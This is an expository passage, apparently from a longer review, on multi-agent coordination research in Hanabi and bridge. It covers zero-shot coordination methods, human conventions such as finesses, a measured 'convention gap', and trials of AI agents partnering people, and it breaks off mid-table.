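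The Other-Play researchers had tried K-level reasoning in Hanabi without success. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results from training all five levels at the same time, instead of the usual approach of finishing one level before starting the next. At level 5, this raised the average cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14, and training took one day in total instead of one day per level.

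Training one level at a time lets an agent adapt too closely to a partner that never changes. The level 5 agents scored an average of 22.77 with the level 4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. With those new partners, they lost all three lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% with their training partners. When all the levels train together, each agent's partner keeps changing and, early on, moves almost at random. The partner's moves then reveal less about the hidden cards, so the agent has to rely more on literal information. Level 5 agents trained this way lost all their lives in only 0.6% of games with new level 4 partners.

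Cui and colleagues improved the result again by training one more agent to play well with every level. That agent averaged 23.29 in cross-play. K-level reasoning needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can deal imagined hands, but it doesn't guarantee in general that agents will avoid arbitrary choices. In the lever game, any of the nine levers worth 1 is a best response to a random partner, so two separately trained agents would usually choose different levers.

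Other researchers have tried to prepare agents for new partners by changing how they train them. Andrei Lupu and colleagues' method, trajectory diversity, trains agents with partners made to play differently from one another. Keane Lucas and Ross Allen's Any-Play modifies training to discourage private conventions. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Lucas and Allen designed Any-Play for partners trained by other algorithms. This is harder than zero-shot coordination as Treutlein and colleagues define it, where all the designers use the same method.

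### More randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm can match or beat these specialised methods in Hanabi if its bonus for entropy is set high enough. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available moves. Designers commonly include a small entropy bonus so that an agent keeps trying different moves.

A simple game shows why a larger bonus helps. Two players each choose move A, B or C at the same time. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either player chooses C, they score 1. Agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on A or B, so agents from different runs choose different moves half the time and score 0 on average.

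With an entropy bonus of weight *α*, training settles where each move's probability is proportional to exp(*Q*/*α*), with *Q* again the move's expected score. At *α* = 1.2, the only such outcome is for each player to choose the third move about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. Neither player favours the first or second move, because the bonus for spreading probability evenly outweighs the gain from favouring the same move as the partner. After training, the designer has each agent always choose its most probable move, which is the third, and the pair scores 1 every time. Forkel and colleagues found that at *α* = 1.0 the agents still settled on one of the first two moves.

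Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of this general type has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all of the game's symmetries without anyone having to list them. The proof applies to an idealised form of training that follows the exact direction of improvement in tiny steps and stores a separate entry for every situation. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to larger steps based on samples, but they found a mistake in the extension and withdrew it. They still think the extended result is true. The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

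In two-player Hanabi, raising *α* from 0.01 to 0.05 in training increased agents' average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while their self-play average barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With five players, cross-play rose even more, from 0.32 to 23.59, with a higher *α* and a different network design. Designers don't need to agree on an exact value, because agents trained with different values were almost perfectly compatible as long as the values were high and close together.

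The table compares average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column lists what each method needs besides the ordinary game.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | None |
| Other-Play, with card prediction | 24.14 | 21.77 | List of symmetries |
| K-level reasoning, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | None |
| K-level reasoning, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | None |
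| K-level reasoning with a final best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | None |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | Simulator for imagined hands |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (Forkel and colleagues' version) | 24.35 | 24.30 | Simulator for imagined hands |
| Standard algorithm, low entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 | None |
| Standard algorithm, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 | None |

The agents in the first row vary in network design, which makes cross-play harder, and Forkel and colleagues used only four training runs for each of their rows. The differences among the top rows are small, but the last two rows differ by nine points because of a setting that many designers would consider minor.

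A high entropy bonus doesn't work in every game. In Yokai, cross-play caught up with self-play only when the bonus was so large that the agents learned very little. Forkel and colleagues also built a version of Cat and Dog in which removing the barrier takes away 8 points, leaving the pair with 2. With a high bonus, Alice learned to end the game for 1 point instead, because Bob's moves were still so random during training that she couldn't rely on him to name an animal he could see. A high bonus wouldn't solve the two-round lever game either. A partner who chooses at random gives the other player no reason to prefer repeating to switching, so both would keep choosing at random and average 0.

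### Partners who trained another way

Every score in the cross-play column depends on both designers having chosen the same method. If they choose different methods, their agents can fail to coordinate. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent pulls the tenth lever and a self-play agent never does, so the pair scores nothing.

Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi with two unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot, one of their Other-Play agents, used rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot used colour hints instead, because it had received extra reward for them early in training. Level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.78 points with Color Bot but only 14.46 with Rank Bot. Two designers could therefore lose more than nine points by choosing different methods for zero-shot coordination, even if both methods were respected. Other-Play agents did even worse with Color Bot, averaging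 4.05.

Higher levels of off-belief learning didn't help with every partner. Between levels 2 and 4, the average score with Color Bot rose by three points, while the average with Rank Bot fell by about 1.5. The additional inferences seem to suit a partner that signals with colours. Cui and colleagues' best K-level agent had more even scores, averaging 17.62 with Color Bot and 17.01 with Rank Bot, perhaps because it had trained with partners from every level.

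*Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) criticises the field for concentrating on partners trained by the same algorithm, which doesn't require an agent to play well with unknown partners such as people. Supporters of zero-shot coordination can reasonably reply that cross-play is an easy first test. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) argues that a method is unlikely to produce agents that cooperate with anyone else if its own agents can't cooperate with each other. But agents that pass may still fail with people, because every training run could produce the same policy, and that policy could confuse a person.

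People also use information that these methods deliberately ignore. Treutlein and colleagues mention a puzzle in which two friends have lost each other in New York and must each guess where the other will go. They can choose a famous landmark because both know what it means to people, but an agent that treats all labels as interchangeable can't use this knowledge. Still, in Hanabi, each further level of off-belief learning improved both cross-play and the average score with an imitation of human players, although that average never reached 17.

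## How much do human Hanabi players say beyond the literal hint?

Experienced Hanabi players often play cards that look risky based on the literal information in their hints, and these plays nearly always succeed. In 425 two-player games from hanab.live, the cards people played had an average 31.4% chance of failing based on literal information alone, but only 5.3% failed. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) treat the difference of about 26 percentage points as evidence that a partner's choice of hint conveyed more than the hint itself.

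### What experienced players teach each other

The community that plays on hanab.live publishes and teaches a system of conventions. It comes from the H-Group, which began in February 2016 and wrote its agreements down as the list grew longer. Players hold their cards in order of age, with the newest on the left. Three rules in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* cover most hints:

- **Good touch.** Players point out only cards that the team will eventually need, so anyone who receives a hint can assume the cards are worth keeping.
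- **Focus.** A hint that points out several cards is mainly about one of them. If it includes the player's oldest unhinted card, which is the next one they would discard, it is about that card. Otherwise it is about the leftmost of the newly hinted cards.
- **Play or save.** A hint about the oldest unhinted card may be a warning to keep it, for example because it is a 5 or the last copy of a card the team needs. Other hints normally promise that the card is playable, either now or once teammates have played the cards that come before it.

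*Hanabi*, a beginner's guide on the forum of Board Game Arena, a games site, teaches a simpler version, "Play left. Discard right", which tells players to play the newest of several hinted cards. Players on the site use different conventions, so the person who opens a table can display the one they want to use. *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023) catalogued the conventions people use, and Fukushima and colleagues note that these "hidden rules" overlap with good touch, playing the newest card and drawing conclusions from the timing of a hint.

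Players can also use a hint to prompt a teammate to play a card the hint does not point to. Suppose Alice and Bob have played all five 1s and no other cards, and have discarded nothing. Alice points out a 3 in the middle of Bob's hand. No 3 is playable yet, and the card isn't Bob's oldest, so the hint can't be a warning. By H-Group's rules, Alice has promised that the 2 below it is available. Neither player has any other hinted cards, so Bob must hold the 2 himself, and he plays his newest unhinted card, knowing only that it isn't a 3. If it is a blue 2, he knows that his 3 is blue and can play it next. Players call this a finesse, and it gets two cards played with one hint token.

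Bob's play would be reckless if he relied only on the hint's literal information. If Alice holds no 2s or 3s, 30 of the cards Bob can't see are not 3s, and ten of those are 2s, so his newest card has only about a one in three chance of being playable.

H-Group has many more such agreements, and some are much more arbitrary. If Alice gives a colour hint that points out a new 5 in a teammate's hand, and Bob would have to play two or more unhinted cards to make it playable, he is supposed to play his second-newest unhinted card at once. Bard and colleagues thought it impractical for people to memorise a detailed policy or expect others to. Chen (2023), who played with the group, writes in *the depth of hanabi* that players who follow the conventions too rigidly do badly in harder variants of the game. Chen also praises a passage in the group's own strategy document that rejects the idea that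 memorising every convention makes a good player.

### Implied meaning and agreed codes

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people can mean more than their words state. Listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the situation requires. If the literal words fall short, listeners work out what else the speaker must mean. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that the passer-by thinks the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant.

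Hanabi players reason in the same way when they take "this card is red" to mean that the card is playable. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives a similar example: most players told "your leftmost card is a two" assume it is playable, even if the team has played the 1s of only some colours.

Grice distinguished between meanings that a listener can infer and meanings that convention attaches to particular words. A finesse uses both inference and convention. Once Bob accepts that a hint indicates a playable card, he can infer that the missing 2 is in his own hand. But he can't infer which of his unhinted cards it is from Alice's helpfulness alone. The players have to agree on a position, and the oldest card would work as well as the newest if everyone used it.

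The rules of Hanabi guarantee that a hint is literally true, but not that what it implies is true. H-Group's "bluff" exploits this. Alice gives Cathy a hint that leads Bob to think he has been finessed, meaning that his newest unhinted card is the one that must be played before Cathy's. Bob plays it, and it is playable but is not the card the hint implied. H-Group allows bluffs only against the next player, and only when that player is certain to respond at once, so the false impression doesn't last long enough to mislead the team.

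### Calculating the convention gap

Written as a formula, the convention gap is:

convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate.

To find the literal chance for one card, Fukushima and colleagues count the copies of each card that the player can't see and that fit every hint so far. In their example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

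| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people played 100 cards in this situation and only 20 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 20 = 42.5 percentage points. The full calculation also uses hints about the player's other cards. If those hints show that another card is the last unseen red 2, for instance, this one can't be a red 2.

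Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information those choices reveal. A partner meets this condition by picking a position in the other player's hand at random and naming that card's colour or rank.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game, without help from chat, telling pauses or an earlier look at the deck.

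A fair shuffle makes all the deck orders that fit what the player has seen equally likely at the start. Under the second condition, the partner would have been just as likely to make the same choices with any of these orders, so the choices give no reason to favour one over another. The literal calculation is then exactly right, and the player can't beat it on average, however they pick cards. In simulations built to meet all three conditions, the gap over about two million plays was −0.01 points.

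If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap therefore means that the partner's choices carried extra information. That information need not come from a convention in Lewis's sense, since a partner who prefers to point out playable cards produces a positive gap without any arbitrary agreement. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the partner conveyed nothing extra, because an agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of zero with any partner.

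### People, programs and mixed pairs

For human play, Fukushima and colleagues used games played on hanab.live over nine days in February 2026. Bots that use H-Group-style conventions also play there, and known bots had played cards in 457 of the 1,055 completed games. The researchers removed those games, along with all plays by accounts that looked automated. For people playing with AI, they used 2,040 games from a 2017 experiment by Markus Eger, Chris Martens and Marcela Alfaro Cordoba. They also simulated games among seven simple agents with hand-written rules, and ran the off-belief learning agents, which interpret more of a partner's intentions at each successive level.

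| Players | Plays | Literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
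| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The rule-based agents' result mostly reflects caution. About 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, and such plays always add zero to the gap. The off-belief agents took more literal risk at each level, yet from level 2 onwards they failed less than half as often as at level 1. A large gap can therefore occur without a human player.

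Human pairs played cards successfully more often than luck and the literal hints would explain. For each turn when someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues checked what would have happened if the player had chosen the card in their hand that was least risky according to the literal hints. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards people chose. Playing the card their partner had hinted most recently would have failed on 26.7% of the same turns, so people weren't simply following that rule either.

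A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 of off-belief learning averages about 24 points, while the human pairs had a larger gap and averaged 18.5. Players who wait until they are certain can have a gap near zero and rarely lose a life.

The human figure also comes from an unusual group, players with access to a published system. Casual players may well have a smaller gap. Experience with a particular partner seems to matter less. In the follow-up study, Fukushima and Puphal found a gap of 22.1 points for pairs who played together only once in the data and whose members each appeared in at most two of its games, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. The near-strangers had probably already learned the same conventions.

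### The same people with different partners

Comparing human pairs with people who had AI partners is difficult because the two groups used different websites and probably differed in experience. The 2017 experiment allows a better comparison because it randomly assigned one of three AI partners to each game. Outer hints at playable cards when it can, without considering how the person will interpret the hint. Intentional decides what the person should do with each card, then looks for a hint likely to lead to that action. Full chooses hints the same way and also interprets the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

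| AI partner | Literal chance of failure on people's plays | People's failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

Judging by the literal information in the hints, people took similar risks with all three partners, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. The difference was especially large when they played a card straight after a hint. With Outer, 30.8% of those plays failed, compared with 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional. Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information, ruling out an average of 39% of the possibilities across the person's whole hand, compared with about 36% for the other two. But a smaller share of the cards they pointed out were playable (43.5%, against 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional). People seem to have treated the hints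 as suggestions to play, which led to more failed plays with Outer.

Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, so the averages could mostly reflect their habits. But the pattern held when Fukushima and colleagues gave every participant equal weight. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer also had a larger gap with Full. This is good evidence that the partner made the difference, but it doesn't show which part of the program was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to remove the reasoning about intentions from Full or Intentional and test the program again.

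People with AI partners also did badly when they played cards that no hint had pointed out. Based on literal information alone, 72.2% of those plays would be expected to fail, but 84.3% did. If a partner tends to point out playable cards, the cards it doesn't point out are less likely to be playable than the literal calculation assumes. In human pairs, only 22.3% of such plays failed, compared with an expected 68.5%.

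### Where people and off-belief agents differ

In October 2026 Fukushima and Puphal compared people with off-belief agents situation by situation. They used the same human games and checked the results on the separate set of 1,858 games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released from the same website. In the table, "share" is the percentage of all plays. The last two rows overlap with those above them.

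| The card played | Level 5: share | Level 5: gap | Human pairs: share | Human pairs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just received a colour hint | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
| Just received a rank hint | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| Received a hint earlier | 33.7% | +6.4 | 41.1% | +16.8 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 0.8% | +23.5 | 2.9% | +48.8 |
| Older card, never hinted | 0.7% | +18.3 | 2.5% | +43.2 |
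| Partner just gave a colour hint about another card | 0.28% | +13.7 | 2.64% | +61.3 |
| Partner just gave a rank hint about another card | 0.19% | +10.3 | 1.33% | +41.1 |

The first row accounts for about three quarters of level 5's total gap. By level 5, the agents have in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card", and people use such hints with almost the same success.

Fukushima and Puphal conclude that people and agents share the conventions they use most often. On those conventions, the human results were no closer to level 5 than to level 2. This conclusion results partly from how they made the comparison, which excludes the 11 situations, out of 21 examined, where the human gap was larger than every agent's. The table also shows sizeable differences for rank hints and cards hinted earlier, both of which are common.

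The clearest difference is in indirect reference, where a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another. People did this far more often than level 5, and no level came close to the human gap. The sharpest case, which matches the finesse, is playing an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about a different card. In the 193 human examples, the literal chance of failure averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. The second set of games showed the same pattern, though its players came from the same community as those in the first.

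One possible reason is that each level of off-belief learning treats a hint as if the level below had given it. If the lower level never uses a hint about one card to mean another, the next level has no basis for interpreting it that way. Adding more levels wouldn't necessarily help. Fukushima and Puphal tried to explain the human results as a mixture of the agents' levels, but the fit kept reaching the highest depth allowed and still fell short of the human results.

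The agents' conventions led to mistakes when the partner didn't share them. When level 5 played with level 1, which chooses colour hints mainly for their literal information, 13.3% of level 5's plays straight after a colour hint failed, compared with 0.8% when it played with a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two level 1 agents averaged 21.09. Levels 2 to 5 were much more compatible with one another.

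### What happens when a convention is blocked

A large gap shows that plays succeed more often than the literal hints predict, but not how much the team depends on those plays. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal blocked level 5 agents from making certain plays. An agent that preferred a blocked play had to make its next best move instead. Because blocking any play disrupts the game, they also blocked plays at random, equally often, for comparison.

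When neither agent could play a card immediately after receiving a colour hint about it, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But they often waited a turn instead, and plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66% of all plays, succeeding about as often as before. When the researchers stopped the agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

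They then divided plays into finer categories and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking the largest contributor alone reduced the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking at the same rate. The eight separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight categories together reduced the score by 1.84. When only one category was blocked, the agents could use the hint in another way, such as playing the card later. Blocking several categories removed those alternatives too.

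These losses come from agents that had never trained under the restrictions. With retraining, they might find other ways to communicate and lose less. The test also couldn't show how much indirect reference helps people, because the agents used it too rarely for blocking it to matter.

### Do imitations of people keep their conventions?

Researchers often test agents with human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play to stand in for human partners. Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 of the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. For comparison, they trained an imitation of level 5 in the same way on a similar amount of data.

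The human imitation scored zero in every game with its own copy, so its conventions were measured in games with level 5. It had learned the most common one. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card, the gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. It did much worse with indirect references. After a colour hint about another card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. When it played its newest card without any hint about that card, 95.5% of the plays failed. The imitation of level 5, by contrast, kept most of level 5's pattern.

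Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to how rarely these plays appear in the training games. The choice of partner may also have contributed. Level 5 hardly ever uses finesses, so even a skilled human who treated its hints as finesses would often play the wrong card. The level 5 imitation is an imperfect comparison because it had learned its partner's conventions. A fairer test would pair the human imitation with a partner who uses finesses.

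More data might also preserve the rarer conventions. Imitations of level 5 became more faithful as the number of training games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their own two-player proxies on 101,096 games, then improved them with reinforcement learning that encouraged them to keep playing like people. Fukushima and Puphal did not test those proxies, so it is unclear whether an agent that does well with them would also understand a human partner's finesse.

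## What makes an AI a good partner for a person?

Designers can prepare an agent for human partners by stopping it from developing arbitrary codes, as Other-Play and off-belief learning try to do, or by teaching it the conventions people already use. In tests with programs that imitate people, teaching conventions worked better when the agent learned from a very large collection of human games. Off-belief learning, which uses no human games, did better when fewer than 2,000 were available. People also judge a partner by more than the score. In one trial, three players came within a point of a perfect game with one agent but still strongly preferred another.

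### A partner who never changes

Lockhart and colleagues wanted a bridge bidder that people could partner. They used WBridge5, with its human-style bidding, as a stand-in for a person. A neural network first learned to imitate WBridge5 from a million deals, and could then predict 93.9% of its calls on new ones. It went on to improve in rounds, using a version of Borel search:

1. For each hand, the search considers up to four calls that the current network rates as most likely.
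2. It simulates the rest of the auction after each of those calls on sampled deals. The player and the opponents bid like the latest network, but the partner always bids like the original imitation of WBridge5.
3. The network learns to make the calls that led to better contracts more often, and the next round starts from the new network.

The unchanging partner in step 2 keeps the agent compatible. If the agent opened 1♥ to show spades, the simulated partner would expect hearts, the pair would usually reach a poor contract, and the search would make that bid less likely. The agent can still improve its judgement within the system, for example about which hands are worth a game contract.

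The network also changes gradually. The search multiplies the network's probability for each call by

exp(*v*√*R* / *t*),

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *v* is the call's average score, *R* is the number of sampled deals, and *t* is a constant, set to 300 in training. Suppose the network gives one call a probability of 90% and another 10%, but the rarer call averages 100 points more over 25 deals. Its odds rise by a factor of exp(100 × 5/300), or about 5.3, which takes its probability from 10% to 37%. The call has to keep doing well in later rounds to become the usual choice.

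For comparison, Lockhart and colleagues trained a "partnership" agent to play with copies of itself. The only change to the search was that the simulated partner also used the latest network, so the partners' bids could change together.

| Agent | As WBridge5's partner (IMPs per deal) | As a team against WBridge5 (IMPs per deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Compatible agent | +0.28 | +0.36 |
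| Compatible agent, searching during the match | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Partnership agent | +0.11 | +0.57 |
| Partnership agent, searching during the match | +0.12 | +0.85 |

For the middle column, Lockhart and colleagues replaced one of four WBridge5 players with the agent, in each seat in turn, and added up the gains. A score of zero means that the agent was as good a partner for WBridge5 as another WBridge5. The agent also fills four seats in a team match, two at each table, so the two columns would be roughly the same if it were equally useful to any partner. The compatible agent's scores were close, at 0.48 and 0.56. The partnership agent scored 0.12 and 0.85, so most of its advantage depended on having a copy of itself as its partner.

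WBridge5 still did no worse with the partnership agent as its partner than with another copy of itself, which surprised Lockhart and colleagues. They credit the agent's human-style starting point and gradual updates. Staying compatible appears to lower a team's score by up to 0.29 IMPs a deal, from 0.85 to 0.56. Some of that gap may come from training time instead, since the partnership agent had 16 updates and the compatible agent only six.

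### One expert and 32 deals

Lockhart and colleagues then tested the compatible agent as a partner for a human expert, one of the paper's authors. The agent did not use search during the match. The expert played each of 32 deals eight times, once in every seat with the agent and once in every seat with WBridge5, always against WBridge5 opponents. The order was random, so the expert did not know at the start of a deal which program was the partner. The expert had to ignore anything learned from earlier plays of the same deal and make the same call whenever the situation was identical.

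The expert did better with the agent by 0.97 IMPs a deal, with a standard error of 0.76. A rough 95% range for the true difference is −0.5 to +2.5, which includes zero. The standard error implies that results varied by about 0.76 × √32 = 4.3 IMPs from deal to deal. If the agent's real advantage with people were 0.28 IMPs, as it was with WBridge5, a test would need about 940 deals for the lead to reach twice its standard error. At eight plays a deal, one person would have to bid in about 7,500 auctions.

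The test also compared the agent only with another program, so it can't show whether the expert would have done better with a human partner. The expert's comments are more informative. After reviewing the deals, the expert found that the agent kept to Standard American and its bids meant the same as WBridge5's, but its judgement differed. It competed slightly more aggressively, as modern experts do, and preferred short, direct auctions, which are safer with an unfamiliar partner because they leave less to misinterpret. But the expert had helped to build the agent, and an outsider might have judged it differently.

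### Staying close to human play in Hanabi

A common way to build a Hanabi partner for people is to train one agent to imitate human players, then train a second, called a "best response", to score as highly as possible with the first. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that the imitator has no human examples to guide it in unusual situations, so its behaviour there is more or less accidental. The best response may learn odd moves that happen to make the imitator play well but would confuse a person.

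Hu and colleagues trained a model to imitate human players, using about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. The model averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. An ordinary best response to the model averaged 23.19 when paired with it, which they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

Their own method, piKL3, favours moves that people are likely to make. Its search chooses each move with a probability proportional to

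*h* × exp(*Q*/*λ*),

where *h* is the probability that a human-like policy would make the move, *Q* is the expected score after it, and *λ* controls how much human habits count. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%, but the search expects the rarer move to earn one more point. With *λ* = 10, the probability of the rarer move rises only to 22%. With *λ* = 1, it rises to 40%. As *λ* approaches zero, the search ignores human habits and simply picks the move with the highest expected score.

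The method has three stages:

1. **Model players of different strengths.** The search generates 250,000 games with *λ* ranging from around 1 to around 10, and a new network learns to imitate them. A designer can set this network to play more like an average person or more like a strong one. Its average score with its own copy ranges from 21.81 to 22.66.
2. **Train a partner for those players.** The final agent learns to score well with the simulated players, with a small bonus for moves that people commonly make. The bonus mainly decides between moves of almost equal value.
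3. **Search during the game.** A last search usually keeps to the trained agent's choice unless another move looks much better. It is there to prevent disasters in situations that training did not cover.

Both piKL3 and Lockhart and colleagues' method use search to improve on an imitation. In bridge, the fixed partner penalises unfamiliar bids. In Hanabi, the formula also penalises a move because people rarely make it, even if the simulated partner would respond well.

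### Conventions as ready-made moves

In *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) gave agents human conventions directly instead of having them learn the conventions from game records. Their agents can choose from a list of H-Group's core conventions as well as the ordinary moves. Each convention has a condition and a move for starting it, and a condition and a move for completing it.

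Suppose Alice sees that Bob holds two red cards and that the newer one is playable. This meets the condition for a convention in which a hint covering two cards is about the newest card. If she chooses the convention, the program gives the hint "red". Bob sees that the hint covers two cards, which meets the condition for completing the convention. If he completes it, the program plays his newest card. Alice can't tell Bob which convention she chose, and he may decline if he sees a reason to do something else. The agents therefore still have to learn when to use each convention.

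Bredell and colleagues added these conventions to Rainbow, one of the learning programs in the original partner-swap test. With two players, the self-play average hardly changed, from 20.64 to 20.65, but cross-play rose from 2.91 to 17.02. With five players, self-play rose from 15.26 to 19.05, and cross-play reached 17.69. The cross-play figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come from the best agents in ten training runs. The agents also had trouble learning the convention about a player's oldest unhinted card, probably because Rainbow has no memory of earlier turns.

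Agents that share a list of conventions should understand each other better, so the gain in cross-play is unsurprising. A person who knows H-Group's conventions might understand the agents too, but Bredell and colleagues did not test them with people. The agents also chose ordinary moves about 30% of the time, and the method does not ensure that those moves mean what a person would expect.

### When human games are scarce

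Dizdarević and colleagues launched the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge in 2025 to test how well agents can cooperate with people after seeing only a little human play. They released 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games from hanab.live for designers to use. Each finished agent plays 1,000 games with human proxies on the organisers' server. Designers have to register beforehand, get one attempt, and cannot download the proxies, which makes it hard to tailor an agent to them. In an optional second part, agents predict people's moves in games they haven't seen.

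There are two proxies for each team size. They began as imitations trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, but in three-player games with their own copies, one imitation scored zero 66% of the time and the other 76%. Reinforcement learning that kept the proxies close to the imitations reduced these failures to 0.3% or less. The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of people's moves, three to eight percentage points below the imitations. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

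These checks rest on broad averages, and Dizdarević and colleagues say themselves that the real test of the proxies would be games with people.

The table gives the average scores in the challenge's first ranking. The last row, which was not a competing entry, shows what a best response can score with the full collection of games.

| Method | Human games used | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
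| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitation | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation improved by reinforcement learning | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitation | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

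Fictitious co-play trains an agent to cooperate with many self-play agents, including earlier versions of them. In this comparison, an agent trained with 144 such partners did little better than Other-Play in two-player games and worse in three-player games. A language model ranked first in the three-player games, with a score of 14.62.

With two players, the best response to an imitation scored about three points higher when it had the full collection of games instead of the released ones. Off-belief learning scored between the two, so the better method depended on how much human play was available. But the comparison favours the agent with the full collection, because the proxies learned from the same games. That agent might have done less well with people who had other habits.

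In two-player games, Other-Play's median score was 19, about five points above its mean, so most games went fairly well and the rest went very badly. That pattern fits an agent whose conventions partly match its partner's.

How accurately an AI predicted people's moves was a poor indicator of how well it cooperated with them. The plain imitation agent made the best predictions of any entry but had the lowest average score. The best-response agent was the second-best two-player partner, even though it was one of the worst predictors. An imitation agent trained on so few games can predict most ordinary moves correctly and still make the three mistakes that end a game.

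### Scores with human partners

Early trials with people used hand-written agents based on theories of human communication. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, tested one called Intentional in a 2017 experiment. In 2019, Claire Liang and colleagues tested an agent that used Grice's ideas to look for implied meanings in hints. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports that both agents averaged about 15 points with human partners. The one significant finding in Liang and colleagues' survey was that people were more likely to mistake the team's agent for another person. The participants in Liang's study all came from online gaming communities, so they may have been more skilled than most people.

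The Other-Play paper compared its agent with a self-play agent by having people play one game with each. People averaged 15.8 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent, according to Siu and colleagues. The gap suggests that avoiding arbitrary codes helps human partners too, but the trial was small and used only two shuffles of the deck. Teams also kept their points after losing all their lives, so the 15.8 average isn't comparable with scores from trials that count such games as zero.

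Hu and colleagues ran a more varied trial of piKL3 in 2022. They recruited 56 people through Reddit, Facebook, Board Game Arena and other sites. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The players could not chat, usernames were random, and the programs paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were programs. A lost game counted as zero.

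| Participants' own rating | People | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
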